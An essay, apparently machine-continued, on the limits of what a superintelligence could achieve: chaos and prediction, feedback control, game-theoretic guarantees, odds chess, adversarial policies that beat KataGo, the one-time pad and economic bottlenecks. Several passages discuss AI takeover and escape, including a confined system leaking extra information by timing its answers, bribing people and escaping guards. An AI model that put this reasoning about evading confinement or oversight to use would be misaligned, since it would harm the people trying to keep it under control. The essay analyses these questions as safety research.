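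Newer machine-learning models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physical model and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. These gains are valuable, but most are in forecasts for days that forecasters could already partly predict.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit on useful weather forecasts in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used Google DeepMind's GraphCast model to produce two forecasts for every day of 2020, adjusting the starting conditions of each until the forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. They concluded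 that accurate enough starting conditions would allow useful forecasts far beyond two weeks.

A real forecaster could not adjust today's starting conditions this way, because she does not have next month's weather. The adjustments may also have made up for faults in GraphCast rather than corrected errors in the data. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Its errors fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. The adjustments therefore seem to have corrected some real errors, but much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

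Machine-learning weather models may also be unreliable evidence about the limit of predictability. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig made extremely small changes to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions. In physical models such changes grow very quickly at first, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. Someone who trusted Pangu-Weather on this would wrongly conclude that the atmosphere is predictable indefinitely.

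Lorenz's two-week limit was an estimate from a model, and the true limit could be three or four weeks. These tests have made the exact figure less certain and improved forecasts within it. They give no reason to think that a superintelligence could predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year.

### Predicting people's lives

Setting a horizon for social events is much harder, because nobody has equations for them. Researchers can instead measure how well the best available methods predict what happens to people. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020).

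The data came from a long-running study of American families with a child born around 2000. The organisers gave research teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. 160 teams submitted valid entries.

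The organisers scored each set of predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average. The winning entries were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables.

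Like a test of an AI model, the competition gives only a lower bound on how predictable these outcomes are. The teams tried a range of methods, so a large improvement from the same data seems unlikely, though they had only about 2,100 families to learn from. However, a superintelligence would not have to use the same data, and people often confuse noise with information missing from a dataset.

We can divide the average squared error of any prediction into two parts:

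average squared error = variation that the data cannot explain + error from using an imperfect model.

Suppose predicting the average grade for everyone gives a squared error of 100, the best entry reduces this to 80, and a perfect model of the same data would reduce it to 75. A better algorithm could then reduce the error by only 5 more points. But school records and conversations with the child might bring the error down to 50. If 40 of those remaining points are irreducible noise, meaning they come from things that nothing measurable at age nine could reveal, such as a car accident five years later, the highest possible R² is 0.6. The competition measured the 80 and gave some evidence about the 75, but it could not measure the 40 points that would limit a superintelligence.

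*The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (Lundberg et al., 2024) investigates what the predictions were missing, using long interviews with 40 families from the original study and a mathematical analysis of the sources of error. It concludes that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Forty interviews can show why particular predictions failed, but not how much of the error is impossible to remove.

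Things that look random can become predictable with better data. Sotala (2016) points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. He also cites research in which a computer used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could.

Other uncertainty looks much more permanent. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If each had an even chance of being female, there was a one in eight chance that all three would have been. A superintelligence in 1870 with excellent data on European and Chinese society could not have predicted their sexes, and much of the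 next century's politics depended on them.

### Prediction and control

A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C all winter without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. The same approach, which engineers call feedback, can keep a chaotic system near a target.

Suppose errors in a system grow fivefold at every step, as they do on Heninger's table. Before each step, a controller measures the error to within 0.1 mm and pushes the system back by the measured amount. This leaves at most 0.1 mm of error, which grows to at most 0.5 mm before the next correction, however long the process continues. A forecaster who measures just once, with the same accuracy, could be wrong by 6.25 cm after four steps. The controller's error could also grow that large if it could make corrections only at every fourth step. Control therefore requires a forecast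 that stays accurate until the next correction, and corrections that are quick and strong enough.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that the corrections needed to control a chaotic system can be very small. Such a system repeatedly comes close to patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them, but these patterns are unstable, so it soon drifts away. The operator chooses one pattern and waits until the system comes near it. She then slightly adjusts something, such as a voltage, so that the system's next step brings it closer to the pattern. She can hold the system there by repeating this at each pass. She does not need the system's equations, because she can estimate how it responds from its past behaviour. Later that year, Ditto, Rauseo and Spano used the method to control a chaotically moving magnetic ribbon in the laboratory.

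The method works because chaotic systems respond strongly to small changes, which also makes them hard to forecast. Some can be controlled without measuring them. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first. It usually swings chaotically, but fast vibration can hold it upright.

Some chaotic systems cannot be controlled in practice. AI Impacts explains that the controller must be able to produce the same kinds of disturbance that chaos amplifies, and must act faster than the errors grow. People can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but to choose the weather they would have to adjust their actions every day and act in far more places than they can. If random movements of atoms affect what a brain does, fully controlling the brain would require atom-sized corrections inside it more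 than once a second. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely control a person.

Most goals require much less than complete control. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), the control systems pioneer Ross Ashby thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. For example, a company that wants a customer to renew his subscription doesn't need to control what else he thinks about that day.

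Influencing someone through feedback also requires continuing contact with them. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested that if a system had to keep intervening to influence someone, a retreat in the countryside might free him. The commenter also noted that people can deliberately make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers. If guards roll dice in a closed room to choose their patrol route, a superintelligence outside the room can't reliably predict where they will be, though it could still look for an escape plan that works whichever route they choose.

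### How much the limits matter in practice

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argued that limits on prediction fundamentally limit the ability to make intelligent decisions. Sotala accepted that no AI could make a master plan for every possibility, but replied that it would not need one. A chess expert does not work out the whole game before the first move, but she still beats a novice because she responds better to each position.

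Sotala's main evidence that people are not close to the limits of prediction came from the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast political and economic events. The organisers used Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. In the first year the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Many of the events that ordinary forecasters got wrong were therefore predictable, and he thought that an AI able to consider many more causes at once could do better still.

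In the 2016 version of the paper, Sotala concluded that unpredictability hardly restricts what AI could achieve in practice. He left this claim out of the abstract and conclusions of the revised version in *Physica Scripta*, where he wrote only that AI had a reasonable chance of substantially outperforming humans in many domains. The evidence supports the revised conclusion much better. The superforecasters' results show that most people fall well short of what is possible, but not how much better than the best people a forecaster could be. The possible improvement will also vary by task. It may be only a week or so of extra lead time for daily weather forecasts, and it is unknown for forecasts of political events.

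Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman were more pessimistic about how much intelligence helps. According to AI Impacts, they argued that it matters most in tasks with short time horizons, where detailed prediction is possible, and less in long-term planning, where everyone relies on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive test scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They inferred that people using specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at running a company or a country.

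The Swedish data only weakly support this, because voters and company boards also select for other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts accepted that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but doubted that the benefit falls close to zero. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult.

A small advantage can be worth a great deal if the planner can use it often, as in a long chess match. Kahneman and Klein gave poker as an example of an activity where skill reliably improves the odds although each result is uncertain. A gambler with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet can hardly predict any one result, but after 10,000 equal bets her chance of having lost money overall is about one in 30,000.

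Unpredictability is therefore an objection to a takeover scenario, or to a hopeful plan, if the planner must foresee a particular event beyond the prediction horizon and cannot adjust afterwards. A plan to release an engineered organism once and rely on it to spread exactly as intended might fail for this reason. The objection is much weaker if the planner can watch how the organism spreads and release a modified version the following month.

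## Contests in which a weaker side can limit a stronger one

Unlike the weather, an opponent can deliberately get in a planner's way. In some contests, even a much less intelligent opponent can firmly limit what a superintelligence could achieve. In others, the weaker side can do this only if it has a head start, plenty of time, or a chance to study the stronger side's habits.

### The guaranteed value of a game

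Suppose two players have exactly opposed interests, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Let u(s, t) be the first player's result when she follows strategy s and her opponent follows strategy t. A strategy here is a complete plan that covers every position that could arise. Her guaranteed value is

v = max over s of [min over t of u(s, t)].

The weaker player works out the lowest payoff she could get from each of her strategies, then picks the strategy for which that payoff is highest. If she follows it, her opponent cannot hold her below that payoff, v. This puts an upper bound on what the opponent can achieve, because v accounts for every reply the rules allow, including those nobody has thought of, and his intelligence affects only which of these replies he picks.

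We can find v for tic-tac-toe by working backwards. We label each finished board with its result, then label each earlier position with the best result that the player to move can reach from it. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 positions, and this method labels the empty board a draw.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to label one at a time. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that the game is a draw with perfect play, after a computation they had begun in 1989. To show that a player can secure a draw, they needed only one good move for that player in each position, along with every possible reply, so they could skip most positions. A superintelligence could not beat a program that plays from this proof, but it could still beat people, who cannot memorise it.

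A player may have a strategy that guarantees a result even when nobody knows what that strategy is. In Chomp, two players take turns biting a rectangular chocolate bar. Each bite removes a chosen square and everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned bottom-left square loses. On any bar with more than one square, the first player can force a win. If eating only the top-right square is not a winning first move, her opponent has a winning reply. But that bite would also have removed the top-right square, so she could have made it first and won. The proof does not identify the winning bite, and on a large bar she may have no way of finding it.

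*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses Chomp and Connect Four to distinguish superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which chooses a best move in every legal position. Both games have exact solvers, so researchers can check each move. They cannot do this for chess or Go from the opening position, and a program that beats everyone at those games may still be far from perfect.

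When players move at the same time or hide information, the guarantee applies to the average result. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal chances will break even on average against any opponent, however good he is at reading people, but can still lose a particular round. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro's strategy carries a small risk of losing in two moves, so a beginner who plays the right opening has some chance of beating it. Its designers wanted a strategy that would perform well against the best possible opponent, even if a different one would score better against weak players.

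### Chess with missing pieces

Nobody knows what result each side can guarantee in chess. But stronger players have long given odds, starting without a piece to even up the game, and these games show how large a disadvantage superior skill can overcome.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* put AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. It predicted that AlphaZero should therefore play at about 1,500 without its queen, and that a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it reliably. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero would score about one point in 300 games against that grandmaster.

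Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Between 2024 and 2026 versions of it gave odds to some of the world's best players:

| Leela's missing piece | Opponent | Human's time (start + extra per move) | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3 / 10 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 s | 15 / 18 |
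| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 / 14 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 / 8 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5 / 9 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 / 16 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 / 14 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 / 59 |
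| Rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 22 / 31 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 14 / 34 |
| Queen | Players rated over 3,000 at one-minute chess on the website Lichess | 1 min | 363 / 446 |

The prediction was wrong for very fast games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura only drew a match of very fast games against Leela playing without a queen. By late 2025, Kaufman thought that a person needed to be close to an international master, the title below grandmaster and usually rated around 2,400, just to break even with the queenless program in blitz.

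The prediction looks better in slower games. By the same rule, playing without a rook, worth five pawns on the usual count, should lower a program's rating by 1,000 points, from 3,500 to 2,500. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela performed at 2,321 there, compared with 2,909 in blitz against top grandmasters. The Jerusalem figure comes from only 31 games, many of the opponents were young players who were probably underrated, and Leela was playing up to 12 of them at once. Still, a grandmaster with an extra queen and 90 minutes would probably win.

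Extra time helps the weaker side more because it has the better position and mainly needs to avoid mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with a move accuracy below 97%, as Lichess measures it, and some people lost with 92%. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concluded that anyone good enough to beat the program in a slow game must have some "fair time control" at which the two are even. In a real conflict, people facing a system that thinks thousands of times faster than they do would be in something like a blitz game, unless they could slow the contest down.

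None of these scores is an upper bound on what a program could do without a piece. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) points out that Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, yet Leela did far better against Liang, whom it played nine months later, after its developers had trained it specially for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that this training used games in which Leela started a knight down against a program that imitated strong human players. The Navara match therefore did not show the limit of what skill could do without a knight. Even in the match against Benjamin, which Benjamin won narrowly, Leela was taking only a second or two per move (*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, forum thread, 2025).

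Leela wins these games through its opponents' errors, and a perfect opponent would beat it. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, keeping up the tension matters much more in odds chess than playing the best moves, and the program often has to give away further pawns to do it. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games in which Leela played without its queen in return for a knight. Leela steered towards blocked positions where people could not see how to win, and Xiong was the only player to finish with more wins than losses.

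A weaker player can do better by playing for a draw instead of a win. In the thread about Nakamura's matches, a player with a Lichess rating of 2,082 posted three blitz games that he drew against Leela, which played without a rook. He blocked the position with pawns and shuffled his king back and forth, in one game until move 125. Nakamura, who was trying to win, lost seven of 14 games. Three games that the player chose to post are thin evidence, though, and Leela's settings make it quick to accept draws when it is behind.

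### How weaker programs beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download for the board game Go, is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs to play against a fixed copy of it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. They then added a rule to prevent this and trained a second attacker, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. It won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72%.

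The attacker loses to amateurs at Go, but it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving it nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat anyone.

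A rating system cannot represent this. It gives each player one number, so if KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker, KataGo should beat the attacker easily. Wang and colleagues measure the weakness by a program's exploitability, which is how much the best possible reply to it gains above the value of the game:

exploitability of t = [max over s of u(s, t)] − v.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, has an exploitability of 0.25 points a round. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the best replies exactly for some games, but Go has about 10^172 positions, too many for an exact calculation. In Go, a successful attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability,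 and a failed search for attacks gives no upper bound.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the original attack no longer worked, but a retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. They also trained the attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker but lost 42% of its games to the last one. A newly trained attacker beat the final defender 81% of the time when the defender searched little, but only 4% when it searched more. The researchers also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, which lost 78% of its games to a version of the ring attack.

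The defences made attacks harder but not impossible. Stopping a known attack took little computing. Most of the computing went into finding new attacks, and the defender had no protection against an attack until somebody had found it.

So a system can be superior on average and still lose reliably to a particular opponent. This weakens any argument that a superintelligence would be safe from people because it outperforms them on every test. But it is much weaker evidence that people could beat one, because the attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy that did not learn from its defeats. A person who lost to the same trick ten times would probably look for the cause, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. Developers who hold a copy of a system could search it for weaknesses in the same way as the attackers, provided they do so before it can learn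 from the contest.

### The one-time pad

Cryptography has a guarantee that people can use without special skill. Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob either "attack" (1) or "wait" (0). They have already tossed a coin in private and both written down the result as a key, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the key is 0, she sends her message unchanged, and if it is 1, she sends the opposite. Bob uses his copy of the key to reverse this step.

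Suppose an eavesdropper thinks Alice's message is 70% likely to be "attack", and he intercepts a 0. Either she meant "attack" and the key was 1, with probability 0.7 × 0.5, or she meant "wait" and the key was 0, with probability 0.3 × 0.5. The odds are still 70 to 30, so he has learned nothing about which she meant.

For a message of n bits they toss n coins, which gives a system called the one-time pad. Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949. For any message m and any intercepted text c, exactly one key turns m into c, and each key has a probability of 2^−n. So P(c | m) = 2^−n whatever the message is, which means that P(c) is also 2^−n. By Bayes' rule,

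P(m | c) = P(m) × P(c | m) / P(c) = P(m).

When a message is encrypted with a one-time pad, seeing the ciphertext doesn't change an eavesdropper's probabilities for what the message says. Trying every key doesn't help, because the keys produce every possible message of that length and the eavesdropper can't tell which one was sent. This would be true even for a superintelligence with unlimited computing power.

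Shannon also proved that this perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as messages. That makes the pad inconvenient, since Alice and Bob must share a new random key as long as everything they will ever send. Most encryption uses a short key many times, so it is safe only if there is no shortcut to finding the key, which no one has proved. Such assumptions can turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis apparently did.

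The proof that the one-time pad is secure assumes that the key is random, secret and used only once. If a sender uses a key for two messages, an eavesdropper can combine the intercepted texts so that the key cancels out, leaving a result that depends only on the messages. In the 1940s, Soviet services issued some pads twice, and American codebreakers read parts of the messages.

Even a perfect pad keeps only the content secret. The eavesdropper can still see when Alice writes and how much, and he can change bits on the way, so that "attack" arrives as "wait". A superintelligence that wanted the message would presumably start by photographing the pad, bribing Bob, or putting a microphone in the room where he reads his messages aloud.

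### Cats, emus and physical means

The weaker side sometimes has an advantage because intelligence alone cannot move anything. Cegłowski argued in his 2016 talk that Stephen Hawking, though vastly more intelligent than his cat, could not have got it into a carrier against its will, because even a lifetime of studying cats would not have let him talk it into going. He compared this to an AI on a server, which would at first have no body and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. He thought that even a strong, healthy Einstein would have to use force, and that the cat could do pretty well against him. In his last example, the Australian army hunted emus with machine guns in the 1930s, and the birds defeated it by scattering and avoiding pitched battles.

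Cegłowski's examples show that a large advantage in intelligence does not guarantee success by a particular method. They are less convincing as evidence of limits on what the more intelligent side can achieve. Owners get cats to the vet every day by putting food in the carrier, wrapping the cat in a towel or asking someone else to help, as Hawking could have done. Western Australia had more success against emus when it paid hunters for each bird, and they killed tens of thousands in 1934.

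People are also easier to influence with words than cats are. A system that can talk to people can offer them money, threaten them, or tell them something useful. Cegłowski anticipated part of this reply and suggested that a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That is possible, but it is an odd assumption to make about a system that by definition far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks, since understanding people is one of those tasks.

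The argument that a weaker side can limit a stronger one works best against a system with no money, no helpers and little time. In a comment on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay about AlphaZero, Yudkowsky claimed that weaker minds suffer more in complicated and poorly understood domains. He wrote that present-day Russia could easily overrun the eleventh-century world. Another commenter answered that this relies on Russia's tanks and factories, and that two hundred people with only modern knowledge might not get far. A newly built AI is closer to those two hundred people, but the factories would already exist and it would need only to gain the use of them.

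### When the rules do not fix the options

The secure limits in this section all depend on a list of what the opponent may do. In checkers, the rules provide that list. In Shannon's proof, the eavesdropper can only read the transmitted text and think about it for as long as he likes. Yudkowsky thought chess was much closer to tic-tac-toe than to a real war.

Suppose the player planned for a set of replies T, but her opponent really has a larger set T′ that includes all of T. Then, for any strategy s,

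min over T′ of u(s, t) ≤ min over T of u(s, t).

Giving the stronger side more options can lower, but never raise, the result that the weaker side can guarantee itself. If a tic-tac-toe program could also reach the internet and, in Yudkowsky's example, pay a bystander to punch its opponent, the proof that perfect play leads to a draw would still be correct, but it would no longer describe the contest. In a war or a struggle for control of a company, nobody can list all of the stronger side's options, so nobody can use such a list to calculate what the weaker side is guaranteed.

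People can sometimes restrict a system's options. Suppose engineers have checked two designs for a bridge and ask a confined system which to build. It can answer only A or B. If that answer is its only effect on the world, the worst it can do is lead them to build the worse design, and they can work out how bad that would be without knowing how intelligent the system is. With 20 such questions there are about a million combinations of answers, and the engineers would have to be willing to accept every one. They would also have to control when each answer appears, because a system that can choose when to answer can send more than two different messages.

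## Ceilings from experiments, materials and time

Much of what people hope a superintelligence will do involves waiting. Cells take days to grow, factories take years to build, and a trial that measures how long patients live can take a decade. A step or input is a bottleneck if it limits the whole process however much everything else improves. Bottlenecks usually give far lower ceilings than physics does, but these ceilings are less secure because a planner may find a way to avoid the slow step.

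### Amdahl's law

The simplest version of the argument comes from computing. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that they can share. Suppose a process takes one unit of time, nothing can accelerate a fraction f of it, and the rest becomes s times faster. The new time is f + (1 − f)/s, so

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s) ≤ 1/f.

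However large s becomes, the whole process never runs more than 1/f times faster.

Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, of which scientists spend nine designing molecules, analysing results and writing reports, and three waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. The waiting is a fraction f = 0.25 of the total, so the ceiling is a fourfold speed-up. A system that does the scientists' work ten times faster finishes in 3.9 years, and one that does it a million times faster finishes in three years and about five minutes.

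Suppose the system replaces the animal studies with simulations and recruits only patients in whom the drug should act quickly. People would still need 12 years to carry out the new programme, because it requires more analysis, but they would spend only 1.2 of those years waiting. This makes f = 0.1, so the ceiling on the speedup rises to ten times.

The fourfold ceiling was correct for the first workflow, but the system exceeded it by changing the workflow. To bound V*, the best result in the option set, we would need to know the shortest possible wait in any workflow, including those nobody has designed. We sometimes know this minimum. For example, observing what a drug does to people after ten years takes at least ten years, though a blood test might predict it sooner.

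The law limits how long one programme takes, but not how many can run at once. With enough laboratories and patients, a system could start 1,000 programmes together and finish them all in three years.

### Limits on speed and limits on the final result

A delay limits what a system can achieve by a certain date, and the limit matters less for later dates. In the earlier example of a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, a four-year delay capped the lives saved over ten years at 640,000, or 64% of the deaths. Over 50 years the same delay would cap them at 4.64 million, or 93%.

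A limit on the final result, by contrast, stays the same however much time the system has. If a fifth of patients would not respond to any possible treatment, the system could never cure more than 80% of patients.

People often argue that a system would need a long time to achieve something, then claim that it could never achieve it. "It would take decades to build the factories" may be true, but it is no reason to think that the factories will never exist. The delay can still be very valuable to people trying to stop a hostile system.

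### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so that the least productive tasks, the weak links, hold back the rest. Suppose a fraction f of the tasks stays at its old productivity while the others become s times as productive. The standard formula for total output, compared with its original level, is

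Y = [f + (1 − f) × s^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for too little of another. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Amdahl's law. For any σ below 1, output cannot exceed (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its original level, even if s is infinite. If σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

| Elasticity σ | Ceiling on output when f = 0.25 |
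|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 256 times |
| 0.9 | about 262,000 times |
| 1 or more | None |

The ceiling is so sensitive to σ that it is of little use unless somebody can measure σ accurately. The formula also assumes that workers stay on their original tasks. If machines take over three quarters of the tasks and the displaced workers all move to the remaining quarter, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 4 to 16.

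*A.I. and Our Economic Future* uses the computer as a historical example of weak links. Jones observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data, in a draft that warns its numbers may change. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, they attribute about half of past growth to automation and find that AI may bring explosive growth, but that weak links delay it by 75 years. Their scenarios vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites 4% higher output by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in their fastest scenario growth reaches 13% a year by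 2040, which would double output in less than six years. Its author expects at least 30%, mostly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

The two sides disagree about dates. Neither has shown that any task will stay slow forever, and a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at choosing calculations and hypotheses. The remaining weak links would be mostly physical. *The industrial explosion* suggests that a system could ease these by first directing human manual workers so well that they approach the productivity of today's best, and then building robots once people can't work any more efficiently.

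Weak links also do not limit the damage a system could do. In a passage that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, Jones argues that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can be very damaging. A system that could not double a country's output might still be able to halve it by attacking the banks.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has tried to list what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He names five things that would limit it:

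- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can forecast a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works.
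- **The laws of physics.**

Amodei treats only the last as absolute. He expects intelligence to find ways around the others over time, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

For biology, he guesses that such a system could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress, and that these discoveries depend mainly on talent. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. More thinking could presumably have shortened that delay.

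He is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, even though the average rate would be at least as high. The longer period leaves more time after a fixed initial delay. Any system would have to build instruments and wait for its first experiments, but afterwards it might run a huge number of projects in parallel.

Clinical trials look like the hardest delay to shorten. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and statistics partly supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average effect divided by the standard deviation between patients. That is 1,600 patients per group if d is 0.1, but only 64 if d is 0.5. A much better drug therefore needs a much smaller trial, but its patients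 don't respond any sooner. Amodei points out that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, but those trials could show a result quickly because unvaccinated people fall ill quickly in a pandemic. A trial of a drug against ageing would take much longer to show a result, which is why he wants reliable early signs of ageing to measure.

A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest people for all of those 5 to 10 years. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that AI will probably improve itself, but he expects the effect to be modest because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. *The engineer as magus* criticizes him from the other side, for confusing "artifice with intelligence" and so turning engineering into a kind of magic.

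The commenter's objection matters more here because it makes Amodei's tenfold figure a forecast about one level of ability, not a ceiling on a superintelligence. The forecast is also rather fragile, because it depends on which discoveries are used as examples. CRISPR was delayed by the lack of an idea, but a list of discoveries that had to wait for a better microscope would suggest a lower figure.

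### What the atomic bomb cost

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the Manhattan Project as a historical test. The project gathered some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos. But the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

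Better thinking could have saved more than the 4% of the project's cost that went to Los Alamos. Scientists and engineers also had to work out how the plants should operate, so a great deal of thought went into the other 96%. The project paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work, and a planner who knew could have skipped the worse ones. It also tried gas centrifuges but dropped them. Modern centrifuges need only a few per cent of the electricity that gaseous diffusion, one of the methods the project used, requires for the same job.

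The example does show that the bomb needed both scientists and physical resources. Mukunda quotes Robert Oppenheimer's 1945 testimony to Congress that there would have been no bomb without scientists, and none "if there had been only scientists". Even the cheapest route required ore, electricity and a large industrial plant. Los Alamos did not own these, but the government supplied them because it wanted the bomb. A system that could win over a government or pay a contractor might get them the same way.

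Another of Mukunda's examples counts against his conclusion. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and their aircraft flew. Mukunda fairly uses the story to show that quick feedback matters more than brilliance, but the Wrights also replaced an expensive experiment with a cheap one.

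### How quickly people adopt AI

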